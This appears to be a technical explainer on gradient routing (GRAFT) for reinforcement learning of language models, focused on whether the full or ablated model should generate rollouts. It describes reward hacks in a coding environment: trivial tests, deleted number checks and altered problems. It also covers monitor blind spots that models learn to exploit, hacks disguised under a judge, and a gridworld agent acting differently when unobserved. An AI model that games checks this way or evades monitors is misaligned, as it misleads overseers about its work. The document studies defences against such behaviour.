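# Which model should generate the rollouts when reinforcement learning routes misbehaviour into a removable module

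## What a removable misbehaviour module is, and where the choice of policy arises

A removable misbehaviour module is a small set of extra parameters that developers add to a neural network before training and delete before deployment. During training, the module collects what the network learns from unwanted behaviour. The training discussed here is reinforcement learning, in which a language model writes answers to a prompt, a program or another model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each complete answer is called a rollout.

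The rollouts could come from the full model, which has the removable module switched on, or from the ablated model, which has it switched off and is the version users will eventually get. The choice affects which behaviours appear during training and what the ablated model learns from them.

### Reward hacks and the monitor's blind spot

The module is meant to deal with reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task its developers had in mind. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, studied it in a coding environment called Countdown-Code, where the model receives two files. The first, solution.py, lists numbers and a target, for example 44, 19 and 35 with a target of 98, and leaves a blank for an arithmetic expression that uses each number once. The second, test.py, holds the function that checks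 the expression.

The honest answer is 44 + 19 + 35. But the model has to return both files, and the reward depends only on whether the returned solution passes the returned test, so the model can earn the same reward in other ways. It can replace the test with a trivial test that accepts anything. It can delete the lines that check which numbers the expression uses, so that the bare number 98 would pass. Or it can change the numbers in solution.py and solve an easier problem.

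Developers can add a monitor, a classifier that flags rollouts it judges to contain misbehaviour. Monitors often miss some kinds of misbehaviour systematically, and Ward and colleagues reproduced this with a monitor that flags every trivial test and no other hack. The obvious way to use such a monitor is to subtract a penalty from the reward of every flagged rollout. When they did this with the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, the trained model never wrote a trivial test. Instead, it deleted the number check on about 26% of rollouts, up from 1.6% before reinforcement learning, and changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who saw only the monitor's flags could have concluded that the model did not misbehave.

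An example shows how a penalty can have this effect. Suppose the training algorithm compares four answers to the same prompt: the honest sum, a trivial test, a deleted number check and a plain wrong answer. Their rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 0.75, so the deleted check exceeds it by 0.25. A penalty of 1 on the trivial test changes the rewards to 1, 0, 1 and 0. The average falls to 0.5, and the deleted check now exceeds it by 0.5. The honest sum has the same advantage, so the outcome then depends largely on which of the two the model produces more easily.

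Realistic monitors have similar problems. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems where it could overwrite the function that runs the tests. They penalised outputs flagged by a language model judge or by a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Most runs still ended in hacking. Under the judge, the hacks also became more disguised, with the share that had a block of explanation after the code rising from 5% to 29%.

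The pattern of a monitor's errors seems to matter more than their number. Wong and colleagues made monitors by randomly flipping correct labels, and found that one with only 70% accuracy did at least as well as realistic monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Random errors leave the model nothing to exploit. They also tried dropping flagged rollouts from training. With the probe, this stopped the model from shifting its activations to escape detection, but the model kept using hacks that the probe had misjudged from the start.

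Penalties do not always fail. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) describes training runs in which rewards shaped by a monitor kept hacking low across all three random seeds. After training, the monitors still detected nearly all of a fixed set of hacking responses. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose environments in which penalties produce undetected hacks, and did not measure how common such environments are.

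### Gradient routing and the two modules

Gradient routing leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor's flags to decide which parts of the network learn from each example. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea. Training a neural network involves computing a gradient, which gives the direction each parameter should move to improve the objective. Gradient routing multiplies parts of that gradient by weights that depend on the example, where a weight of one lets the update through and a weight of zero blocks it. The forward pass, which computes the output from the input, stays the same, so a parameter can help produce an answer without being updated on it.

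Cloud and colleagues call their method Expand, Route, Ablate. It adds new parameters to a model, sends the learning from unwanted data into them, then deletes them. In one test, they trained a small language model on children's stories and tried to remove its competence at stories about forests and trees. When only some of the forest and tree stories were labelled, routing removed more of that competence than filtering out the labelled ones did, but it somewhat worsened performance on the other stories.

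Cloud and colleagues also tried the idea on a reinforcement learning agent in a five-by-five grid, where it should reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The supervisor could only sometimes see which of the two the agent had reached, and the agent could tell when the supervisor could see. Ordinary training produced an agent that avoided ghosts when observed and headed for nearby ghosts when not. They instead routed the observed episodes into separate diamond and ghost modules, then steered the agent with the diamond module alone. At an oversight level of 5%, this agent performed about as well as those trained with other methods did at 30%.

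Ward and colleagues brought the approach to reinforcement learning on language models with a method they call GRAFT. They freeze the original model and add two modules to every layer. The kept module stays in the deployed model, and the removable module does not. Each module is a set of new neurons alongside the layer's existing block of neurons (its MLP), so that for an input $x$ the full model computes

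$$\text{MLP}(x) + g_{\text{kept}}(x) + g_{\text{rem}}(x)$$

and the ablated model computes the same sum without the last term. In Qwen3-8B the two modules together add about 0.7% to the parameter count. Both start with an output of zero. At the first training step, then, the full and ablated models write answers with identical probabilities, and it makes no difference which one generates the rollouts. They come apart only as the removable module learns.

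The modules need to be separate for this to work. Ward and colleagues also tried LoRA adapters, a common add-on that adjusts a model's existing weight matrices, and found that they localised behaviour less well. They think this is because two such adapters add up to a single change in the same matrix, so examples that update both tend to push them towards similar content.

In Countdown-Code, the monitor does not flag the honest sum, so that rollout updates both modules. It flags the trivial test, which updates only the removable module. It does not flag the deleted number check, so this hack can update the kept module too. The method is vulnerable to such undetected hacks, but they did little harm in the experiment. The full model came to write trivial tests on up to 38% of rollouts, but after Ward and colleagues deleted the removable module, hacks of all kinds occurred on only 1.6%, compared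 with 4.7% before reinforcement learning.

Gradient routing also has uses outside reinforcement learning. Anthropic has developed a version called Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules, which approximates several models trained on differently filtered data in a single training run. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, so someone has to decide which version of the model should generate it. This choice doesn't arise when the training text already exists, as it did for the children's stories.

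### The policy gradient and GRPO

Reinforcement learning researchers call the model a policy and write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The policy gradient is the direction that raises the average reward $J$:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

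The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the change in the parameters that makes answer $y$ more likely. The factor $A$, called the advantage, is the answer's reward minus a reference value called the baseline. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a baseline that does not depend on the answer reduces the noise in the gradient estimate without changing its expected direction.

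The symbol $\pi_\theta$ appears twice in the formula. The one under the expectation sign is the model that generates the answers, and the one inside the brackets is the model whose probabilities the algorithm differentiates. The formula assumes that these are the same model.

Ward and colleagues and Wong and colleagues both train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt it goes through these steps:

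1. Sample a group of answers from the current model. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, and Ward and colleagues used 16 in Countdown-Code.
2. Score every answer.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward, which serves as the baseline. (GRAFT leaves flagged rollouts out of this mean.)
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation. In the penalised example above, rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 become advantages of +1, −1, +1 and −1.
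5. Update the model with a clipped probability ratio.

The ratio in the last step compares the model under update with the model that wrote the answer, one token (word or piece of a word) at a time:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad \text{maximise } \min\big(\rho_t A,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the model that generated the group, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. Once the updates have made a token from a good answer more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely as it was, the formula stops pushing its probability up. Likewise, it stops pushing down the probability of a token from a bad answer once that token is less than $1-\varepsilon$ times as likely as it was. The formula uses a ratio because developers usually take several updates from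 one batch of rollouts. Ward and colleagues, for instance, generated 1,088 rollouts at a time for Qwen3-8B and divided them among four updates. The ratio is 1 at the first update and drifts afterwards. GRPO can also include a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, which Ward and colleagues left out in Countdown-Code.

### On-policy and off-policy training

Training is on-policy when the model that generates the rollouts (the sampling policy) is also the model whose probabilities the algorithm differentiates (the updated policy). It is off-policy when the two differ. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that the usual policy gradient algorithms are derived as on-policy methods but are slightly off-policy in most applications. One reason is that training reuses a batch. Another, which *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) emphasises,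 is that large training systems often generate answers on separate machines that run an older copy of the model.

The mismatch matters because the policy gradient is an average over the updated policy's own answers. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, point out that drawing the answers from another model without correction does not give the gradient of the average reward. The classical remedy multiplies each answer's contribution by an importance weight, the updated policy's probability of the answer divided by the sampling policy's. This corrects for answers that the sampling policy produces too often or too rarely. However, the weights cause other problems when answers are long.

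A removable module can create a different kind of gap, between the full model and the ablated one. The gap between an old copy of the model and the current one closes as soon as the machines load the latest parameters. The full and ablated models differ even when their shared parameters are identical, and the difference grows with what the removable module learns. By the end of the Countdown-Code runs, one version was writing trivial tests in a large share of rollouts and the other almost never did.

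### Three decisions and four combinations

It is easy to run together three separate decisions in this kind of training: which model samples the answers, which model's probabilities the algorithm differentiates, and which parameters receive the resulting gradient. Leaving aside clipping and importance weights, one expression contains all of them. For module $k$, either kept or removable, the update from a rollout is proportional to

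$$m_k(y)\, A(x,y)\, \nabla_{\theta_k} \log \pi_U(y \mid x), \qquad y \sim \pi_S(\cdot \mid x)$$

where $\pi_S$ is the sampling policy, $\pi_U$ is the updated policy and $m_k$ is the routing weight, which is zero when the rollout must not change module $k$.

Blocking a module's gradient stops the module from changing but does not switch it off. When GRAFT processes a flagged trivial test, the kept module still contributes to the probability of the answer, but its routing weight is zero, so it does not change. The kept module's gradient also depends on whether the removable module is on during the calculation. If it is on, the gradient shows how the kept module should change while the removable module is also contributing. The same rollout generally gives the kept module a different gradient when the removable module is off, so updating the kept module with the removable module on is not the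 same as updating the ablated model.

The decisions constrain each other in one case. If the updated policy is the ablated model, the removable module plays no part in the calculation, so its gradient is zero whatever the routing weight. Training the module therefore requires updating the full model.

The source of the rollouts can also interfere with the routing. The LessWrong post *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes an attempt to sort hacks from honest answers using directions in the model's internal activations. Four ready-made hacks were inserted into each early batch to save time, and the model wrote the remaining answers. Deployed hacking fell to zero, but it also fell to zero with a direction derived from text about vampires and werewolves. The post concludes that the router could have been separating inserted answers from the model's own. A monitor that judges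 only an answer's content would be less prone to this error, but anyone who mixes rollouts from two sources should check for it.

Since the sampling policy and the updated policy can each be either the full or the ablated model, there are four combinations.

| | Update the full model | Update the ablated model |
|---|---|---|
| **Sample from the full model** | On-policy: no importance weights | Off-policy: weight by ablated probability ÷ full probability |
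| **Sample from the ablated model** | Off-policy: weight by full probability ÷ ablated probability | On-policy: no importance weights |

The on-policy cells need no importance weights beyond GRPO's usual ratio for reused batches. Even in these cells, routing deliberately leaves the flagged rollouts out of the kept module's update, so that update differs from the true policy gradient.

If the full model both samples and receives the update, the removable module has plenty of hacks to learn from, but honest answers may become rare, and nobody scores the answers of the ablated model, which is the version users will get. If the ablated model does both, it learns from its own answers, but the removable module learns nothing and the kept module learns any undetected hack. If the full model samples and the ablated model receives the update, the ablated model could learn good answers that the full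 model finds, as long as the two models' answers are similar enough to keep the importance weights manageable. If the ablated model samples and the full model receives the update, the removable module can still learn, but only from hacks that the ablated model continues to produce.

GRAFT uses both on-policy cells. Its routed steps sample from and update the full model, and a smaller number of anchor steps sample from and update the ablated model. Ward and colleagues report no run that samples from one version and updates the other.

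## Sampling from the full model

Most of GRAFT's rollouts come from the full model. In each round of sampling for Qwen3-8B, the full model generates 16 answers to each of 64 Countdown-Code prompts, or 1,024 in total. The ablated model generates only 64 answers, for anchor steps on separate programming problems that offer no way to hack.

### One training step

Ward and colleagues process the full model's answers as follows:

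1. The full model samples a group of answers to each prompt, with both modules switched on, and the environment scores them with its ordinary reward.
2. The monitor reads every answer and splits the batch into flagged and unflagged rollouts. It changes no rewards.
3. The algorithm computes an advantage for every rollout, flagged or not, using the mean reward of the unflagged rollouts in the group as the baseline.
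4. It runs each answer through the full model again, computes the GRPO loss, and works out the gradient for both modules.
5. For the kept module, it sets the gradient from flagged rollouts to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.
6. For the removable module, it doubles the gradient from flagged rollouts and leaves the rest unchanged.
7. A modified version of the Adam optimizer turns the two gradients into parameter changes.

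Leaving out the anchor steps, the two gradients are

$$g_{\text{kept}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_y \big(1 - M(y)\big)\, \nabla_{\theta_{\text{kept}}} \ell(y), \qquad g_{\text{rem}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_y \big(1 + M(y)\big)\, \nabla_{\theta_{\text{rem}}} \ell(y)$$

where $\ell(y)$ is the loss for answer $y$ under the full model, $N$ is the number of rollouts in the batch, and $M(y)$ is 1 if the monitor flags the answer and 0 if it does not. The four example answers from Countdown-Code would get these weights:

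| Answer | Reward | Flagged? | Weight in the kept module | Weight in the removable module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest sum | 1 | No | 1 | 1 |
| Trivial test | 1 | Yes | 0 | 2 |
| Deleted number check | 1 | No | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | No | 1 | 1 |

The wrong answer has a negative advantage, so training updates both modules to make it less likely. The trivial test keeps its full reward, so training makes the full model more likely to write trivial tests by updating only the removable module. But the full model also writes the next batch of rollouts, so trivial tests become more common in them.

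This kind of routing acts on parameter gradients, whereas the original method of Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients at the activations, the intermediate values that pass through the network. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which uses gradient routing to remove dangerous knowledge from language models, explains that blocking gradients at the activations also alters the gradients of all the other parameters, because errors can no longer travel back through the blocked part. GRAFT avoids this because, on a flagged rollout, the gradient still passes through the kept module to earlier layers. The removable module therefore receives exactly twice the gradient it would have had without routing.

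### Why GRAFT doubles the gradient

An unflagged rollout updates two modules of the full model, but a flagged rollout updates only one, so the full model would learn flagged behaviour more slowly without a correction.

A short calculation shows by how much. Write $u_{\text{kept}}$ and $u_{\text{rem}}$ for the gradients of an answer's log probability with respect to the two modules. After a small plain gradient step of size $\eta$, an unflagged answer with advantage $A$ changes its own log probability under the full model by about

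$$\eta A \left( \lVert u_{\text{kept}} \rVert^2 + \lVert u_{\text{rem}} \rVert^2 \right)$$

A flagged answer loses the first term. If the two gradients are about equally large, the answer's log probability changes by half as much, and doubling the remaining term makes up the difference.

The doubling matters because the full model generates the rollouts. Without it, a trivial test would gain probability half as fast as a deleted number check with the same advantage. The full model would then drift towards hacks that the monitor misses, as it does under a reward penalty, but more slowly. Ward and colleagues give the same reason for doubling, which is that the monitor would otherwise act indirectly as a reward signal.

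The factor of two is right only if both modules contribute equally. For this reason, Ward and colleagues gave them the same number of parameters, and they did not test unequal sizes. They mention exploratory runs in small environments where the two modules' gradients did not differ strongly in size. This suggests the factor is roughly right, although they did not publish the measurements.

### Why Adam needs changing

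A standard optimizer would undo part of this. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient, $m$, and squared gradient, $v$, and moves the parameter in proportion to $m / \sqrt{v}$. If every gradient becomes ten times larger, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ both grow tenfold, so the step stays the same. *Adam* (2014), which introduced the optimizer, lists this among its advantages.

Adam's rescaling is a problem for GRAFT because the routing weights change the overall size of each module's gradient. Suppose the monitor flags 40% of a batch, and every rollout contributes a gradient of 1 to a given parameter in each module. Without routing, the average gradient is 1 in both modules. Routing lowers it to 0.6 in the kept module and raises it to 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.4 in the removable one. Ordinary Adam would rescale both gradients to the same step size, so both modules would learn as fast as if the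 monitor had flagged nothing.

GRAFT therefore uses the routed gradient $g$ for one average and the unrouted gradient $\bar{g}$ for the other. For each module:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\, g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\, \bar{g}^{\,2}$$

Here $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly the averages change, and $\bar{g}$ is the gradient with every routing weight set to 1. In the example, the steps are now proportional to 0.6 and 1.4. They add up to 2, as they would without routing, whatever the share of flagged rollouts. In real training, flagged and unflagged rollouts push parameters in different directions, so this holds only approximately. Ward and colleagues report no comparison with ordinary Adam, so it is unclear how much the change matters in practice.

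Updating the model on a rollout takes about as much computation as ordinary training with the same number of added parameters, if the software processes flagged and unflagged rollouts together. A simple implementation would need separate passes through the model for the two kinds.

### Why these rollouts need no importance weights

In GRAFT's target-task steps, the full model both writes the answers and supplies the probabilities that go into the gradient. The ratio in the GRPO formula becomes

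$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{full},\,\theta}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{full},\,\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

with both modules switched on in the numerator and the denominator. The ratio therefore moves away from 1 only as the parameters change over the four updates on each batch, and clipping removes the incentive to push it beyond 0.8 or 1.28.

Routing does not disturb this. Ignoring clipping, the expected update to the kept module is

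$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{full}}}\big[ (1 - M(y))\, A(y)\, \nabla_{\theta_{\text{kept}}} \log \pi_{\text{full}}(y) \big]$$

The full model both generates the rollouts and is used to compute the update, and the routing weight depends only on the answer. The rollouts therefore come from the right distribution for the update GRAFT is designed to make.

The expression also shows how close GRAFT is to filtering, in which developers drop flagged rollouts from training. In both methods, a flagged rollout adds nothing to the kept module's gradient. But GRAFT trains the removable module on the flagged hack, whereas filtering trains no part of the model on it. What the removable module learns changes both the answers in the next batch and the probabilities used to compute the kept module's gradient. Ward and colleagues compared the two methods in six toy environments, using a much smaller model,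 SmolLM2-135M. Filtering still produced high rates of undetected hacking, while models trained with GRAFT hacked less than those from any other method they tested. Since the kept module ignores flagged rollouts in both cases, much of this difference probably comes from having the removable module switched on during sampling and updating. The experiment does not show whether its presence matters more during sampling or during updating.

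In practice, even these rollouts are slightly off-policy. Most training systems generate answers with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two give slightly different probabilities for the same parameters. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two ratios that are easy to confuse:

- The **update ratio** compares the current model with the version that wrote the answers, with the training program computing both probabilities. GRPO's clipping handles this one.
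- The **mismatch ratio** compares the training program's probability for a token with the generating program's probability, for the same version of the model. It needs its own correction.

For SmolLM2-135M, Ward and colleagues put the generating program's probabilities in the denominator, so their ratio is the product of these two factors. This mismatch comes from the software, so it would exist even without a removable module, whichever version of the model wrote the answers.

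### Training improves one model and users get another

The more serious mismatch is in the objective. Sampling from the full model and updating the full model raises the average reward of the full model:

$$J_{\text{full}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{full}}}[\,r(y)\,] \qquad \text{but users get} \qquad J_{\text{ablated}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{abl}}}[\,r^*(y)\,]$$

Here $r$ is the reward used in training and $r^*$ is the reward for honestly doing the task. Routing is meant to address the difference between the rewards, but it does not directly address the difference between the models. Ward and colleagues point out that without anchor steps, their procedure never directly optimises the ablated model's answers.

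Deleting the removable module can remove some of the honest behaviour learned in training. As a simplified example, suppose the log-odds of an honest answer are $k + r$, where the kept module contributes $k$ and the removable module contributes $r$. Both start at zero, so the model answers honestly half the time. Honest answers update both modules equally, and training stops when the sum reaches 2, which corresponds to 88% honest answers. Each module then contributes 1, so deleting the removable module leaves only $k = 1$ and lowers the rate to 73%.

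The full model would earn the same reward during training whether the kept module had learned everything or nothing, but the deployed model would answer honestly 88% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. Ward and colleagues suspect that something like this happens in practice, and suggest it as one reason why GRAFT often does worse on the intended task than methods such as reward penalties.

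The toy environments provide the clearest evidence. When Ward and colleagues left out the anchor steps, the ablated model's performance on the intended task fell to near zero in two of the six environments and below the untrained model's in another. They also found the ablated model's hack rate sometimes fell only after the full model's reward had levelled off. The usual training curve shows the full model's reward, so a developer who stopped training when that curve flattened could delete the module too early. Testing the ablated model separately throughout training would be safer.

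Methods that train on existing text can avoid the problem more easily because they don't have to sample the text from a model. *Beyond Data Filtering* sets the removable parameters to zero in the forward pass on data whose content the model should retain, so training directly improves the version that developers will deploy. In reinforcement learning, doing the same with the full model's rollouts would make the update off-policy.

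### The Countdown-Code experiment

The main test of this approach is the Countdown-Code experiment. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues built the environment to measure hacking exactly (*Countdown-Code*, 2026). A separate check, which training never uses, compares the expression with the original problem to show whether the model really solved it.

The model also needs to hack occasionally at the start, or the removable module will have nothing to learn from. Khalifa and colleagues trained models on about 15,600 worked answers written by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which contained hacks. Qwen3-8B did not learn to hack from reinforcement learning alone, but its hacking rate peaked at 80–90% when they trained it on these answers first.

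Ward and colleagues copied this preparation. Their starting model hacked on 4.7% of rollouts, with trivial tests in 2.0%, deleted number checks in 1.6%, changed problems in 0.8% and other hacks in 0.4%. Every prompt allowed all three main types of hack, and the monitor flagged only trivial tests. The researchers trained GRAFT with eight random seeds and each of the other methods with three.

| Model | Hacks as a share of rollouts |
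|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.7% |
| Ordinary GRPO | Trivial tests on most rollouts |
| Reward penalty | About 26%, by deleting the number check |
| GRAFT without routing, after deletion | About 22% |
| GRAFT, full model | Trivial tests on up to 38% |
| GRAFT, ablated model | 1.6% |

The ablated model had a low hack rate and still gave honest answers. Its task performance was 79.2%, compared with 60.2% for the starting model. Ward and colleagues also tested a model with only the removable module switched on, and found that the hacking had moved entirely into that module by the end of training.

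The row without routing is a control. In those runs the full model also generated the rollouts, and Ward and colleagues deleted the removable module afterwards, but every rollout updated both modules. The resulting model did as well as GRAFT on the task but still hacked about 22% of the time. So sampling from the full model and then deleting part of it is not enough, and the monitor also has to control which part learns from the hacks.

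*Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes a partial exception. One later run left out the inserted answers that had confounded the early results. The model had two adapters whose starting values pointed in opposite directions, one towards hacks and one towards honest solutions, and no monitor routed the gradients. After training, the model hacked on 53% of test prompts with both adapters on, and on about 20% with the hack adapter removed. The starting values seem to have concentrated some of the hacking in one adapter, as routing does in GRAFT, but less reliably. The run was also short, at 30 training steps.

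#### What the performance figures measure

Ward and colleagues report two different gains in task performance. The gain in the text of their paper is about 16 percentage points, measured in a clean version of the environment, without the two files, where hacking is impossible. The figures of 79.2% and 60.2% come from a table in the appendix and imply a gain of 19 points. The table labels them "task performance" without defining the term. They may be the share of honest solutions in the original environment, where the model can edit the files, but this is a guess. The 16-point figure is safer to quote because its meaning is clear.

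Most of this gain seems to come from the full model's rollouts. Training on the anchor problems alone improved performance on the target task only slightly, while GRAFT without anchor steps reached 77.8% in the same table. So the objective mismatch did little damage in this environment, but Ward and colleagues suspect that anchor steps would be essential in longer training runs.

#### How fair the comparison is

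Ward and colleagues used a learning rate of $1.67 \times 10^{-4}$ for GRAFT and $5 \times 10^{-4}$ for reward penalties, about three times as high. They tuned each rate reasonably, using only the training reward and the number of flagged hacks, which a developer could observe. But the learning rate sets the size of each update, and a larger one can take a model further from where it started, so it could explain part of the difference in hacking. The control without routing does not have this problem because it used GRAFT's learning rate.

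The penalty's failure also depends on the monitor missing some hacks. When Khalifa and colleagues penalised every hack in the same environment, using a different model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct), hacking fell below 20% and honest performance recovered. Every hack in Countdown-Code is easy to catch because it requires a forbidden change to a file, which a simple file comparison reveals. Ward and colleagues deliberately weakened the monitor to imitate environments where no such check exists.

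Ward and colleagues also ranked the finished models as a developer might, by training reward minus twice the rate of flagged hacks. Apart from GRAFT's own models, the top-ranked model was trained with a penalty and hacked on 28% of rollouts.

Two of the other methods, inoculation prompting and preventative steering, resemble GRAFT more closely because they also generate rollouts from a version of the model that is more inclined to hack than the deployed one. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that permits or requests hacking, then removes it. Preventative steering does something similar by shifting the model's internal activations towards hacking. In the main experiment, both reduced hacking less than GRAFT did and solved fewer problems. But when only half of the prompts allowed hacking, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT on both measures, so GRAFT's advantage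 over it may be limited to environments where hacking is possible on nearly every prompt.

#### Results in other coding environments

Ward and colleagues also tested the trained models on problems from two coding benchmarks, HumanEval and LeetCode, presented in the same two-file format.

| | HumanEval: hacks | HumanEval: task score | LeetCode: hacks | LeetCode: task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.4% | 60.5% | 11.5% | 28.7% |
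| Full model | 8.7% | 67.0% | 39.6% | 27.2% |
| Ablated model | 1.2% | 68.9% | 9.9% | 31.3% |

Deleting the removable module brought hacking back to roughly the starting level in both. Task scores rose slightly after deletion, but the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. On LeetCode, most of the full model's hacks wrote the expected answers directly into the solution, a hack it could not have learned in Countdown-Code.

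The results were worse for prompts less similar to the training prompts. In four of the five formats that Ward and colleagues tried, the full model hacked at about the same rate as the starting model, so there was little hacking to remove. Deleting the module still lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points because, as the log-odds example predicts, the module held some of what the full model had learned about solving problems.

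### The gridworld experiment

Researchers had sampled from a full model in this way before. In the 2024 gridworld experiment of Cloud and colleagues, the agent had two expert networks, one for diamonds and one for ghosts, and a gate that decided how much each contributed. For a state $s$, the combined output was

$$\Gamma(s)\, E_{\text{diamond}}(s) + (1 - \Gamma(s))\, E_{\text{ghost}}(s)$$

where the gate value $\Gamma(s)$ lies between 0 and 1. This whole mixture chose the agent's moves during training, and a basic on-policy algorithm called REINFORCE updated it. Reaching either square earned a reward of 1, so the reward itself gave the agent no reason to prefer diamonds.

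In observed episodes, Cloud and colleagues let only the matching expert learn and trained the gate to favour it. In all other episodes, they let both experts and the gate learn. After training, they fixed the gate at 1, which removed the ghost expert. Both the routing and the trainable gate were necessary. Without the trainable gate, the experts began to specialise early in training, but on average the effect faded. Without routing, the experts did not specialise reliably.

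Cloud and colleagues compare routing to teacher forcing, which feeds a network the correct earlier outputs during training. Teacher forcing can help early in training, but the network then learns from inputs that differ from the ones it will receive later. They argue that routing avoids this distribution shift because it changes only the backward pass. The same mixture generates the rollouts and learns from them, which is also why GRAFT's target-task rollouts need no importance weights.

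This argument covers only the training period. After developers delete a module, the rest of the model may have to handle situations that the module used to handle, and training has not prepared it for them. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires the agent to behave coherently after ablation and that this does not hold in general.

In their language experiment with the children's stories, Cloud and colleagues repaired the damage from deletion with a little extra training on acceptable stories. This is riskier when the deleted module holds a tendency to misbehave, because further training could bring the tendency back, and probably would if the reward function is flawed. They therefore recommend deleting the module without further training, or training afterwards only on carefully labelled data. GRAFT's anchor steps also address this problem by preparing the ablated model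 before deletion.

The gridworld agent also shows a simple version of the objective mismatch. After Cloud and colleagues removed the ghost expert, the agent almost never sought out ghosts, but it would walk into one that lay on the shortest path to a diamond. It had no reason to go around during training, because reaching a ghost earned the full reward. This left its average score about 0.2 below that of an agent trained with a random sample of fully labelled episodes.

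The size of the benefit is also in doubt. In a later rerun with eight random seeds, ordinary training did well for a while and then got worse as the agent learned to exploit the unobserved episodes. Ordinary training performed almost as well as gradient routing when some of the observed episodes were held out and used to select the best-scoring version of the agent. At an oversight level of 1%, it did slightly worse because it never reached the same peak.

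Early stopping of this kind needs correctly labelled episodes that represent the situations the agent will face. The gridworld provides them because the supervisor correctly labels a random sample of outcomes. In Countdown-Code, the monitor never flags a deleted number check, so setting aside more rollouts would not produce a correctly labelled set.

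## How the choice sets the advantage of honest answers

GRPO scores an answer by comparing it with the rest of its group. As *CoRPO* (2025) points out, the resulting advantage measures how an answer ranks among the sampled answers, not whether it is correct. Training can therefore make the same honest answer more likely in one group and less likely in another. The full model hacks more than the ablated model, so the choice between them changes how many hacks the honest answers are compared with.

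The calculations below assume that each group contains some honest answers, which becomes less likely as the full model hacks more. The groups are invented, but the rewards and training rules come from GRAFT.

### Five hacks and three honest attempts

Suppose the full model writes eight answers to a Countdown-Code prompt. Five are trivial tests, which the monitor flags. The other three are honest attempts, one right and two wrong. The trivial tests and the right answer earn a reward of 1, and the wrong answers earn 0.

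Ordinary GRPO subtracts the mean of all eight rewards, 0.75, and divides by their standard deviation, 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.58, and each wrong answer gets −1.73. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives a shortcut for groups with only two reward levels, in which every success has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{number of failures}}{\text{number of successes}}}$$

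Here that is √(2/6), or 0.58 again. A success is worth less the more successes the group contains, and GRPO counts a rewarded hack as a success. (The standard deviation here divides by the group size, as in the version of GRPO in *ClawGym II* (2026). Software that divides by the group size minus one gives advantages about 6% smaller, with the same signs.)

The eight advantages sum to zero, but the kept module learns only from the three honest attempts, because routing blocks the five trivial tests. Those three advantages add up to 0.58 − 1.73 − 1.73 = −2.89, so on balance training would push the kept module away from honest attempts.

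Ward and colleagues noticed this problem. Flagged rollouts tend to have high rewards, since training would not reinforce them otherwise, so the unflagged rollouts usually end up with a negative total. Their solution is to leave flagged rollouts out of the baseline:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean of the unflagged rewards}}{\text{standard deviation of all rewards} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the example, the baseline falls from 0.75 to 1/3. The right answer now gets +1.54 and each wrong answer −0.77, which add up to zero.

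For comparison, suppose the ablated model writes eight honest attempts, three right and five wrong. The monitor flags none of them, so the two baselines are the same.

| Group | Right answer | Each wrong answer | Total in the kept module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, ordinary baseline | +0.58 | −1.73 | −2.89 |
| Full model, changed baseline | +1.54 | −0.77 | 0 |
| Ablated model, either baseline | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0 |

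With the ordinary baseline, sampling from the full model would cut the advantage of a right answer by more than half and more than double the penalty for a wrong one. The changed baseline removes most of this difference. The baseline here moves by 0.42, which is a large shift by the standards of the field. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) analyses methods that shift the baseline on purpose and cites a recommended value of 0.01 for one of them.

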